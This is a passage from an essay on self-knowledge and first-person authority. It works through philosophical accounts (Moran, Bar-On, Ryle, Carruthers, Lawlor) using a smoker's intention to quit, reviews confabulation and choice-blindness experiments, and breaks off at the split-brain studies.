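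Nadia's case shows the same limit. Davidson's argument supports the presumption that she knows what she means by "quit", while Omar may have to work out whether she means for good or except at weddings. It also supports the presumption that she *believes* she intends to quit, but it does not settle whether she does intend to. Davidson wrote separately about "pure intending", in which someone intends to do something but has not yet acted on it. Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, argues that such an intention depends on the agent's first-person judgement. If that is right, Nadia's judgement on Sunday could make it true that she intended to quit, even if Omar's forecast for March is correct.

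### Making up one's mind

Wright once suggested that, with various qualifications, a person intends to do something if and only if she judges that she intends to. Richard Moran thought this left something out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moran, Authority and Estrangement* (2003), a seminar handout on his book, quotes him as saying that people expect a speaker to speak for his convictions and "not simply offer his best opinion about them".

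Moran distinguishes theoretical questions, which a person answers by discovering a fact, from deliberative questions, which she answers by making a decision or commitment. "What will I wear?" is usually deliberative. A man could predict his next outfit from his past ones, but he would still have to choose what to wear. Moran thinks that "do I believe it is raining?" is normally deliberative too. The agent answers it by considering whether it is raining, much as Byrne says, but Moran explains differently why she is entitled to do so. He argues that she could not reason at all unless she had the right to assume that her reasons shape her attitudes, and that this right allows her to treat a conclusion about the rain as an answer about her belief.

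Intentions fit this account better than they fit Byrne's, because there may be no fact about the world from which an agent could infer what she intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Paul argued in 2012 that deciding to do something is normally enough for intending to do it. Someone who has just decided can therefore reasonably conclude that she has the intention without observing her own behaviour.

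Moran uses the example of a patient in psychoanalysis to argue that evidence cannot give an agent this authority. Her analyst persuades her that she feels betrayed by someone close to her, and she accepts this on the evidence. But when she thinks about how that person behaved, she cannot bring herself to say "I have been betrayed". What she has learned about herself is true, but in Moran's view it might as well be about somebody else. He adds that such a belief is cut off from her normal reasoning. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout questions this, because her repressed belief might be the one that responds to the facts about how the other person treated her. This objection seems right, but there is still a difference between being told that one has a belief and being able to endorse it.

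Moran's account is less convincing for desires, because people often want things that they don't consider desirable. He accepts that wanting only what one considers desirable is more of an ideal than a rule. A more general objection is that knowledge usually depends on the thing known. A man knows where his dog is only if his belief about its location depends on where it is. Moran emphasises the agent's control over her attitudes, so he has to explain why exercising that control gives her *knowledge* of them. Ralph, the professor whose sincere judgement about women never affects his conduct, shows that a person can reach a judgement without gaining knowledge of his attitudes.

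Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and then finds at the gaming table that his resolution doesn't restrain him. If Nadia answered her own question with "going by the last four times, I suppose I don't intend to", she would be predicting what she will do instead of deciding. But she can't ignore her past either. Omar's record should affect *how* she tries to quit, for instance whether she stays out of the pub. She and Omar can both be right because she is deciding what to do while he is predicting what will happen.

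Other philosophers in this tradition put more weight on what the speaker does next. Victoria McGeer holds that people who ascribe an attitude to themselves commit themselves to acting on it, and can predict their own behaviour well because they can make the prediction come true. Nadia has so far made little use of this ability. Akeel Bilgrami holds that having a commitment involves being prepared to criticise oneself for failing to live up to it, and to try to do better. Omar can therefore look at how Nadia reacts if she is smoking again in March. If she reproaches herself and makes a new plan, she probably did intend to quit, whereas a shrug would support his suspicion.

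### Avowals as expressions

Wittgenstein suggested that people learn to say "I'm in pain" alongside crying or instead of it. Simple expressivism, which philosophers sometimes attribute to him, is the view that these words are no more true or false than a wince. That would explain why nobody asks for the speaker's evidence. The usual objection is that, unlike a wince, "I am in pain" implies "someone is in pain" and can follow the word "if". Wright thinks expressivists can answer this, because "I promise to be on time" also fits into longer sentences, although people use it to promise rather than to describe.

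He rejects simple expressivism for other reasons. A secret agent might show no pain under torture while his torturers follow his agony on instruments that measure his heart rate and brain activity. If people had no special position beyond being able to express their pain, the agent would know less about his pain than the torturers did, which is absurd. Someone reading quietly may also think "my headache has gone" and give no outward sign. Her thought has the same authority as the spoken words would have, so the authority cannot come from what speech does.

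Dorit Bar-On's neo-expressivism (2004) avoids these problems by allowing avowals to be silent and to be true or false. When someone exclaims "I'm so happy!", her words come directly from her happiness, as a smile does, without her first judging that she is happy. They also state truly that she is happy. Bar-On thinks the speaker's happiness may itself justify the statement without serving as evidence for it, so the speaker can have self-knowledge. *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (Winokur 2021) defends a version on which avowals have authority because they display the speaker's state, whether or not she knows of it in any special way.

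Critics doubt that such a spontaneous utterance can express knowledge, since a dog's moan comes just as directly from its pain. Winokur considers some objections that matter more for Nadia. One concerns dispositional states. An intention to quit lasts through sleep and long meetings, so it is harder to see how it could be voiced as spontaneously as joy. Another is that if a person's words express a state, presumably she must be in that state, but people sometimes sincerely avow attitudes they don't have. If Nadia's words express an intention, Omar is wrong to deny that she has one. If they express only a wish, or disgust at a full ashtray, he may be right. Bar-On's theory explains the authority of the words in the first case, but Omar can't learn from it which case he is in.

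### Authority over later choices

Lawlor (2003), in *Elusive reasons*, accepts the psychological evidence that people make mistakes about themselves. Philosophers had tried to protect first-person authority from that evidence by basing it, as Moran does, on a person's authorship of her attitudes instead of on her accurate description of them. Lawlor argues that newer studies threaten this defence too, because they suggest that a person can author an attitude and still lack authority when she ascribes it to herself. She proposes that self-ascriptions are authoritative at least partly because they reliably express the attitudes that govern the person's further choices and behaviour.

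This makes Nadia's history relevant to her authority as well as to Omar's forecast. If her announcements about smoking have never guided what she did, they carry little authority, however sincere they are. Her statement "I intend to come to your wedding" might still carry a great deal. Wright could agree, since he rules out only a general distrust of what she says about her attitudes. Her four relapses also don't prove that her intentions were idle. Each time, she may have bought nicotine patches, told her colleagues and avoided the pub for three weeks. If so, her intention was real because it guided those choices, even if her addiction eventually led her to smoke again.

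Lawlor's account is the easiest of these to test, but also the least independent of evidence. Although Nadia doesn't need to consult her record before she speaks, Omar can use it to decide how far to defer to her.

### What the better observer cannot take over

Winokur remarks that our loved ones are sometimes in the best position to say what is on our minds. Suppose Omar is right nine times out of ten about whether Nadia really intends to quit, while Nadia herself is right only seven. A doctor deciding whether to book Nadia a follow-up appointment might do well to ask Omar.

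Even so, Omar cannot form Nadia's intention for her. If he says "Nadia intends to quit" and she has no such intention, he is mistaken. But if she forms the intention and then lights a cigarette, she has failed to do what she resolved to do. If she changes her mind, she does so by deciding, and he then has to find out. A matched observer could therefore detect her intentions more accurately than she does and still have no standing to answer for her.

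This standing is different from a presumption that what she says is true, which Omar's record could well defeat. Moran explains why Nadia has to answer the question, but that is no reason to expect her answer to be true. If an observer does better than an agent in an accuracy test, the fact that the decision was hers does not make her answers more accurate.

### Traits, moods and causes

Nadia cannot make herself patient by sincerely saying that she is. On Wright's view, as on Ryle's, people have no special way of knowing whether they have traits such as honesty, patience and courage. They only have more chances to observe themselves than others do. Conceit is a partial exception because it consists partly in forming certain beliefs, and people can have authority about those beliefs.

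Moods also fall outside Moran's account, because a person does not make up her mind to be irritable on her third day without a cigarette. Wright's and Bar-On's accounts do cover statements such as "I feel elated". But if Nadia snaps "I'm fine!" at Omar, she claims to be calm in an irritated tone. Bar-On can count both the words and the tone as expressive behaviour, but Omar still has to decide which to believe.

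None of these philosophers gives a speaker special authority about what caused her decision. Suppose Nadia says she is quitting because of her daughter's asthma, a week after the price of cigarettes went up. She can decide that the asthma is a good reason to quit, but that doesn't make it the cause of her decision. Psychologists have found that people often name the wrong influences on their choices. Keeling argued in 2018 that this habit of inventing reasons shows that people feel obliged to know the reasons for their attitudes, but feeling obliged to know them doesn't mean that they do. Nadia's resolve gives her no advantage over Omar in judging whether she would have decided to quit at the old price, because that is a question about cause and effect.

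## The view that actions are the best interpreters of thoughts

Omar used Nadia's conduct to decide how far to believe her. John Locke recommended much the same policy in 1689, in an argument about morality. He wrote that he had always thought "the actions of men the best interpreters of their thoughts". The sentence comes from *No Innate Practical Principles*, a chapter in Book I of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (chapter 2 or 3, depending on the edition).

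### Locke on practice and profession

Locke was arguing against the belief that moral rules are innate, meaning that God or nature has stamped them on every human mind. If they were, everyone would agree with them. Locke pointed out that people break them all the time, but his opponents could answer that even the rule-breakers agree with the rules in their thoughts. His reply can be set out in steps:

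1. Nobody can conclude that a moral rule is innate unless everyone assents to it.
2. Most people act against such rules, and some openly reject them.
3. Defenders of innate rules say that these people still assent inwardly.
4. People's actions are the best evidence of what they assent to.
5. The defenders therefore haven't shown that everyone assents, or that the rules are innate.

Locke only has to show that nobody has proved that thieves accept honesty, not that thieves reject it. He adds that a moral principle that never affected anyone's actions would be strange. The desire for happiness, by contrast, which he accepts as innate, constantly influences everyone's actions.

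Locke supports the fourth step, which matters most here, by explaining why people's words are poor evidence. Someone who benefits when others keep their promises has a reason to praise promise-keeping, whatever he privately thinks of it. Locke says the rule of treating others as one would like to be treated is "more commended than practised".

Weakness of will is an obvious difficulty for this view, because a man can believe that he ought to keep a promise and still give in to temptation. Locke accepts that breaking a rule does not show ignorance of it, at least where the offender still acknowledges the rule and his fear of shame or punishment shows some respect for it. He counts it as evidence against assent when people break a rule "confidently and serenely", with the approval of everyone around them, as he says the Greeks and Romans did when they left unwanted infants to die. Locke therefore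 considers more than the act itself, since an offender's blushes, excuses and attempts at concealment are also conduct and can show that he believes in the rule he broke.

Hypocrisy seems to support Locke's view, since the actions of a man who praises honesty but cheats his customers reveal what he really thinks. But people can fake actions as well as words. Locke himself describes a highwayman who deals fairly with his partners. Locke doesn't conclude that the highwayman believes in justice, because the same man robs the next honest traveller he meets, and a gang whose members cheated each other would break up. An observer who saw only the fair dealing would misjudge him.

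Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that pretence can't be universal. To fake remorse is to behave as remorseful people do, so nobody could fake it, or be fooled by the fake, unless people could usually recognise real remorse. Ryle says that an observer who suspects a man of only pretending to be devoted to a cause would like to see what he did if it required half his fortune. The observer may never get to see this, and even a long record of conduct can fit more than one set of thoughts.

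Locke's sentence is about how to tell what *other* people think. In Book II of the *Essay* (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), he says everyone has a private source of ideas that "might properly enough be call'd internal Sense". The two passages are compatible, since a man might look inwards to know his own mind while others have to judge it by his actions. Locke even appeals to inner awareness in the paragraph about actions, where he says that if nature had printed moral truths on our minds, "we could not but perceive them constantly operate in us". His sentence would undermine the agent's advantage over observers only if agents also had to interpret themselves.

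### Ryle on overhearing oneself

Ryle thought that actions reveal thoughts. He attacked the doctrine that people are constantly aware of what goes on in their minds and can also inspect it, in both cases without error. He proposed instead that John Doe can, in principle, find out about himself in the same ways as he finds out about Richard Roe. In practice he has different evidence about the two men, and he doesn't always have more about himself.

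A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy, ambitious and witty by following his work, noticing his excuses and comparing him with other pupils. If the teacher wonders whether he himself is lazy, he has the advantage of witnessing all his own excuses. But he finds it harder to compare himself with others fairly, because he is also the person being judged.

Ryle treats understanding in the same way, although it seems more private than laziness. A student may feel a "click" as she follows an argument in a lecture. If she then finds she can't rephrase the argument or give an example, she will take back her claim to have understood it, despite the click. She will also accept that a classmate understood it if he can do these things, even if he felt no click.

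Special access seems more plausible for knowledge of what one is in the middle of doing. A speaker generally knows where her sentence is going, while her listener can only guess. Ryle insists that such gaps in knowledge are "differences of degree, not of kind". A wife, he says, is less surprised by the turns of her husband's conversation than she was when they were engaged.

Ryle puts more weight on unguarded talk than on any other evidence about a mind. Someone grumbling fretfully at a knotted shoelace isn't trying to describe his state of mind, but anyone who hears him can tell that he is annoyed, and he can hear himself too. People also talk to themselves silently, and Ryle says they "eavesdrop" on this talk much as they might on another person's speech. What they learn may still be incomplete. A man may know that he is whistling "Tipperary" without knowing that he is doing it to look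 calm, or know that he is feigning calm without knowing that his agitation comes from a guilty conscience.

Silent speech lets Ryle explain how people know thoughts they have never voiced. But it also restores some of the special access he set out to deny, because nobody else can hear it. Ryle replies that other people can't read his diary either if he writes it in cipher. However, a friend who broke the cipher could read the diary as Ryle does, and has no comparable way to hear his silent speech. Ryle may still be right that hearing a sentence is different from understanding what it reveals, and that being the only listener guarantees only the hearing.

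People usually take Ryle to be saying that self-knowledge is worse than it seems. *The Rylean Theory Theory, or Inferentialism* (2015), an MIT seminar handout, points out that he also holds that knowledge of other people is better than it seems. A woman often sees at a glance that her friend is bored, without noticing any reasoning. If that counts as inference, the speed with which she knows her own boredom doesn't show that she knows it without inference.

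### Bem's self-perception theory

The psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea into a theory that experimenters could test. According to his self-perception theory, published in 1967 and restated in 1972, people learn their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour and the setting in which it occurs. For example, a man who keeps driving across town for Thai food may conclude that he must like it. If his employer were paying him to review the restaurant, the trips would be much weaker evidence that he likes the food, because the pay could explain them.

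The theory holds that people rely on their behaviour only to the extent that their inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", in Bem's words (quoted in Greenwald 1975). A man with a violent toothache doesn't have to notice that he is holding his jaw to know that he is in pain, but a man who has never given much thought to whether he likes his job may be in nearly the same position as a colleague who watches him arrive early every day. Psychologists have looked for the same effect in emotion, for example by altering the feedback people get from their own faces and voices.

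The main rival to Bem's theory was the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their opinions, and may change their opinions to relieve it. Suppose a student who opposes higher tuition fees agrees to write an essay in favour of them for almost no money. Afterwards she says she doesn't mind higher fees so much. On Bem's theory, she has reasoned, roughly, "I wrote that for next to nothing, so I can't be very strongly against it". On the dissonance theory, writing the essay made her uncomfortable, and she softened her opinion to relieve the discomfort.

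Greenwald describes a case where the two theories make opposite predictions. Suppose the experimenter reminds the student of her initial opinion before she reports her current one. If dissonance explains the effect, the reminder should make her opinion change more, because she is more aware of the conflict. If self-perception explains it, her opinion should change less, because she has a clear inner cue and doesn't need to infer her opinion from the essay.

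The difference also matters for how far to trust her. If writing the essay made her uncomfortable enough to change her mind, she may know her new attitude by some private means and report it accurately. If she inferred her attitude from the essay and the fee, an observer who knew about both could have drawn the same conclusion. But even if such experiments clearly favoured Bem's account, they would support only his conditional claim that people infer their attitudes from their conduct when they have little else to go on. People could still know their attitudes in some better way the rest of the time.

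### Carruthers's single faculty

The philosopher Peter Carruthers drops Bem's condition. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people *always* learn their own attitudes by interpretation, using the ability that they use on others. Psychologists call this ability mindreading, though it involves nothing more mysterious than working out what somebody thinks or wants. The theory has five parts:

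1. Humans evolved a single mindreading faculty for dealing with other people, and only later came to use it on themselves.
2. The faculty takes in sensory information. This includes what a person sees and hears, and also her inner speech, her mental images and her feelings.
3. It interprets this information with the help of background knowledge and facts about the situation.
4. It produces beliefs about someone's attitudes. When that someone is the person herself, the result is a self-ascription.
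5. It works quickly and unconsciously, so she seems to know her own attitudes directly.

Suppose Nadia stubs out a cigarette and says silently to herself, "Never again." On Carruthers's theory, her mindreading faculty uses these words, her disgust and the sight of the full ashtray to produce the belief that she intends to quit. If she had spoken aloud, Omar's faculty would have produced the same belief from somewhat less information. Her silent sentence is evidence that she has made a decision rather than the decision itself.

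Carruthers holds that a person can know her own sensations and images without interpretation, for example that she is picturing a red sunset. The mindreading faculty then uses them as evidence of her attitudes. This helps with Boghossian's regress, because the chain of inferences can stop at a feeling or a sentence in inner speech, neither of which is an attitude.

The faculty must still interpret what it receives. Byrne asks how it could tell that a person sees a tomato, rather than touches one, if it receives only the information that there is a tomato. Carruthers replies, according to MIT's handout, that the information differs between the senses, since sight supplies colour and fine detail while hearing supplies pitch. The handout also raises the question of why decisions and judgements shouldn't reach the faculty directly, as images do. Carruthers answers that there is no evidence they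 do.

Inner-sense theorists such as Nichols and Stich instead suppose that people have a separate mechanism for detecting their own attitudes. The two sides expect different kinds of error. If people interpret themselves, misleading evidence should fool them about their own attitudes as it does about other people's, and their mistakes should feel as direct as their correct answers. A separate mechanism could also fail, but it is hard to see why its mistakes would match those of an outside observer. Carruthers cites extensive evidence that people confabulate about their attitudes, and the best-known work of this kind is Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on the causes of choices.

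Confabulation doesn't settle whether Carruthers is right, however. Someone might have a working inner monitor and rely on interpretation only when the monitor produced no result. People would then sometimes confabulate, as the experiments suggest, but Carruthers would be wrong that they know their attitudes only through interpretation.

Carruthers and his opponents also disagree about which abilities people can lose separately. If people use one faculty to understand both their own minds and other people's, serious damage to it should impair both abilities. Some researchers claim that autistic people can know their own attitudes while having difficulty with other people's, and that schizophrenia can produce the opposite pattern. Carruthers disputes both claims. The first, if true, would be stronger evidence against his view, because nobody should be able to interpret herself well with a faculty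 that no longer works. The second pattern is easier for him to explain, since a person whose faculty still worked but lacked some of its usual information about herself might well understand others better than herself.

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict about an imaginary version of the matched observer. Suppose that Omar received all of Nadia's inner speech, images and feelings for a month, and knew as much about her past as she does. If Carruthers is right, Omar should judge her intentions about as well as she can. If she has an inner monitor that detects intentions, she should still judge them better. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they can't share their feelings and images in this way, though someone who thinks aloud shares part of her inner speech.

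### Whether Katherine wants another child

The hardest cases for an inner monitor may be those where someone has to search for an answer. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes Katherine, a young woman watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or the result of thinking she has been doing on and off without noticing.

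Katherine starts to pay attention to herself. When she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. An acquaintance announces her own pregnancy, and Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it fits. She may feel settled when she says it, or she may think "No, that's not it" and go back to the same thoughts. She can also deliberately imagine having a new baby and notice whether this makes her happy.

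Lawlor calls this "causal self-interpretation". Katherine treats the words, memories and feelings as effects, and asks what would best explain them. A desire for another child would explain them, but so might sadness that her son is growing up, which she has felt for months. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that her method can work, because people can discover motives they weren't conscious of by picturing a future event in detail and noticing how they react.

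If Katherine had a mechanism that turned a desire for another child into the belief that she wants one, it is unclear why she would have to search for evidence of the desire. A defender of inner sense can reply that she doesn't have the desire yet, and that what feels like searching is really making up her mind. Lawlor thinks this misdescribes the experience, since Katherine may feel that she already does or doesn't want a child and that it is important to find out which. But she could feel this way and be mistaken. The philosopher Charles Taylor holds that people's interpretations of their emotions help to shape those emotions, and that their desires are closely connected to their emotions. If he is right, Katherine may partly create the desire by putting it into words. Still, some of her evidence, such as the possible envy, came before she had settled on any interpretation, and an existing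 desire would explain it well.

Lawlor allows that many desires are much easier to know. A thirsty woman knows that she wants a drink, and plausibly nobody could have so simple a desire without knowing it. Cassam's *Self-Knowledge and Inference* suggests that she may infer even this, but so fast that she doesn't notice. In Cassam's own example, a diner orders champagne and immediately realises that he wanted a vodka martini. He may have changed his mind, but he may also have learned from his reaction what he wanted all along.

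Unconscious inference is possible, but that is weak support for the claim that it happens every time. Cassam also argues that self-knowledge must rest on inference because Boghossian's other two options, that it rests on inner observation or on nothing, fail. That argument works only for someone who agrees that they fail. Its conclusion is also broader than what Ryle or Bem had in mind, because Cassam counts Byrne's step from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" as an inference, and that step doesn't use the thinker's conduct.

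Katherine hardly uses her conduct either. Her sister could see her linger over the baby clothes, but not what she was remembering. So even if Katherine infers what she wants, it doesn't follow that her sister could infer it equally well. But if years go by and Katherine never reaches an answer, Lawlor suggests that she may feel pressure to explain her inaction and say "I wanted it, but not enough". Her sister is as well placed as she is to make that inference from conduct.

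### The two behaviourists

Nobody has to watch herself to find out that she is in pain or that she is thinking a particular thought. Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Knowledge* repeats a joke Paul Ziff told in 1958, in which one behaviourist meets another in the street and says, "You feel fine! How do I feel?" The joke is part of an objection to the view that people can learn about their own minds only by observing their behaviour or by asking someone who has.

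This is a good objection to that view, but Ryle, Bem and Carruthers all allow people more evidence about their own minds than the behaviourist in the joke has. Ryle's John Doe can listen to his own silent speech. Bem's theory applies only where inner cues are poor, and Carruthers accepts that people know their sensations without interpretation. Many people regard Ryle as a behaviourist whose best ideas later philosophers have absorbed and whose mistakes they have discarded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* calls this view a "fundamental misapprehension".

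The joke also depends on which mental state is involved. Asking someone else "How do I feel?" is less absurd about anger than about a toothache. Eric Schwitzgebel describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He sincerely tries to find out whether he is angry and finds no anger. He concludes that he is wrong, as he usually is in such situations: "My wife reads my face better than I introspect."

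Moran objects that people who know their attitudes only by interpretation are alienated from them, like the patient in his example who accepts that she feels betrayed but can't see the betrayal for herself. The reply in MIT's handout is that most of the attitudes people infer will fit what they take to be good reasons for them, so there is usually nothing to feel alienated from. The patient is unusual because the feeling she has learned about doesn't fit her other judgements. Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, goes further and argues that looking for the causes of one's beliefs can be liberating.

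Katherine's case shows that the objection has less force against self-interpretation than it first seems. If she concludes from evidence that she wants another child, and feels at ease with this, she isn't estranged from the desire. She must also still decide whether to have one. Moran is right that she can't make that decision just by looking at evidence about her desires, but it doesn't follow that she must know those desires by deciding.

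Shoemaker would object that a rational person doesn't have to search for evidence of her own attitudes. As Lawlor explains his view, a rational woman who wants something will normally say yes to "Shall I give you this?", and if she understands what wanting is, she will also say yes to "Do you want this?" This works well for a glass of water, but Katherine could be perfectly rational and find "Shall I give you another child?" just as hard to answer as "Do you want one?" Cassam adds that even if nobody could have a desire without knowing about it, people might still know their desires by inference. Amy Kind replied similarly in defence of inner sense.

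### Introspecting by inference

Silins's *The Evil Demon in the Lab* holds that Katherine may introspect what she wants even if she infers it. Silins counts a judgement about one's own mind as introspective if one forms it in a way that is open to nobody else. Suppose you imagine getting no call on your birthday, realise that you would be disappointed, and conclude that you are hoping for one. You have inferred your hope, but nobody else could have learned in the same way that you would be disappointed. An introspective judgement can even rest partly on public evidence, but not on public evidence alone.

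By this standard Katherine is introspecting, but Bem's man with the Thai food isn't. Katherine also meets the stricter standard of not relying on outward behaviour, at least while she attends to her memories and feelings rather than to what she has done. So drawing inferences about themselves doesn't put agents in the same position as observers. Any advantage they have depends on how much their private evidence adds and whether they are really using it.

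People may sometimes think they are consulting their feelings when they are not. In a 2005 experiment that Silins discusses, Brian Wansink and colleagues gave some people an ordinary bowl of soup and others a bowl that secretly refilled itself. Those with the refilling bowl ate 73% more, but rated their hunger and fullness about the same as the others did. Silins thinks it plausible that they really felt fuller, but judged their hunger by the soup they could see, as another person at the table might have. If so, they would have been relying on the sight of the soup while believing that they were consulting their feelings.

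The experiment is weak evidence by itself. Much of Wansink's work has come under suspicion because of dubious research practices. Silins notes, however, that the critics he discusses didn't directly challenge this experiment, and that Barbara Rolls found similar effects with sandwiches and with smoothies that had air added. The sight of the soup may also have changed how full people felt, in which case their reports were accurate. Silins considers this less likely because the difference in how much they ate was so large, but he can't rule it out. Choosing between the two explanations raises the calibration problem again, because an experimenter would need a measure of how full a person feels that depends neither on her report nor on what she ate.

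## Do people know why they acted?

Stated reasons are easier to check than feelings of fullness. Psychologists have used counterfactual tests for about fifty years to find out whether people can say what caused their choices.

### The stockings on the right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey in a shop. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Another 378 people, choosing among four different nightgowns, also favoured the one on the right.

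The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with smells. They suggest that shoppers looked along the table from left to right and waited to choose until they had seen the later items.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they thought of in various categories. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, made students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, eight such pairs doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but they rarely gave them as reasons for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

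People also say they were influenced by things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

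Even people who correctly say why they acted may be guessing. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they usually thought of the solution within 45 seconds. After persistent questioning, slightly under a third said that his hint had helped. But Maier gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

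Nisbett and Wilson admit that their studies have weaknesses. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named another cause could have named a real one. And the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they add that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter.

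*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study has misled sceptics about introspection, because it tested whether people knew what caused their decision process rather than whether they knew the process itself. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and that the last seemed to have the finest knit. If its position made the knit look finer, "I chose it for the knit" could be partly true. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but the position still influenced her choice, and she would have denied that it did.

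### Observers who give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson noticed that people who had not taken part in an experiment made the same mistakes about what influences behaviour as those who had. Bibb Latané and John Darley, for example, had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. Their participants insisted that the other people had made no difference. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to outsiders, the outsiders also said that other people would make no difference.

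Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this more thoroughly by asking women to read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file instead answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

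The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much the reader likes her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
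| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the observers guessed just as accurately (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost worthless, and the observers' guesses were about as bad.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common theories about what influences people. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, they suspect that he has merely asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. The theory may be right, so he may be right about himself, but a stranger could have given the same answer.

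The shared mistakes are the best evidence for this. Two people can reach the same correct answer independently, as when a witness and a detective both name the thief, but if they give the same wrong answer, they probably got it from a common source. The observers had little to rely on except common opinion. Readers who could consult a private record of how they reached their ratings should have avoided at least some of the observers' mistakes.

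However, the figures are group averages and cover only five factors. If the coffee spill lowered the average rating, that doesn't show how much it affected any particular reader. Some readers may have known exactly how it affected them, and the experiment couldn't have detected this.

### Reasons for choosing a rejected face

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

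Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The total rose to at most 26% when the researchers counted every sign in later interviews that someone had noticed. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed no switch, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

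Most participants readily explained choices they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some of the reasons could not have been true. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman and was then shown a dark-haired woman said he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other answers showed traces of the original choice. Someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman might say he chose her because she smiled.

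The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a fluent and confident explanation is no sign that the speaker knew the reasons. They suggest that, on a radical reading, ordinary explanations might be confabulated too, but the experiment doesn't establish that. A man who has forgotten which face he chose, and trusts the photograph in his hand, will look for reasons in that photograph. He might still have given accurate reasons for a choice he remembered.

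Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that participants who seem to miss the switch often notice it and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of the thirty trials, they switched the picture and displayed the new picture for five seconds before participants gave their reasons. Participants mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 115 of the 135 switches they had not mentioned. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened after switches they didn't mention.

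Ten participants never mentioned a switch during the experiment, but all ten later said they had noticed. Nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the study. Eight said they had simply given reasons for choosing the wrong picture, which isn't confabulation because confabulation has to be sincere.

The evidence was weaker when Grassi and colleagues used faces. The 23 participants mentioned 60% of the switches at the time, but afterwards identified only 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned. Their memory for the faces was poor in general, since they also failed to identify nearly half of the switches they had mentioned. They neither mentioned nor later identified about a quarter of the switches. It is also easier to doubt a computer that shows the wrong picture than a photograph that somebody has just handed over.

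Trust in the experimenter seems to matter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a computer version of the experiment with a fake Windows error and sent in an actor to fix it. On the next switched trial, 44% of participants reported the switch if the actor had seemed incompetent, compared with 11% if he had seemed competent and 13% if there had been no error. The difference was no longer clear by the last switched trial.

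Reporting rates vary widely between studies. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that 87 adolescents reported about 10% of switches at the time, but more than half when questioned later. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people reported 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, either immediately or later. Choice blindness is therefore a real effect, but the original 13% probably understates how often people notice a switch. Some of those who explained a choice they hadn't made were probably being polite, or assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

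### The patient with the shovel

Politeness is a less likely explanation for the most famous case of confabulation. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side, and the left half usually controls speech. An experimenter can then show a picture to only one half of the brain by flashing it on one side of the patient's view.

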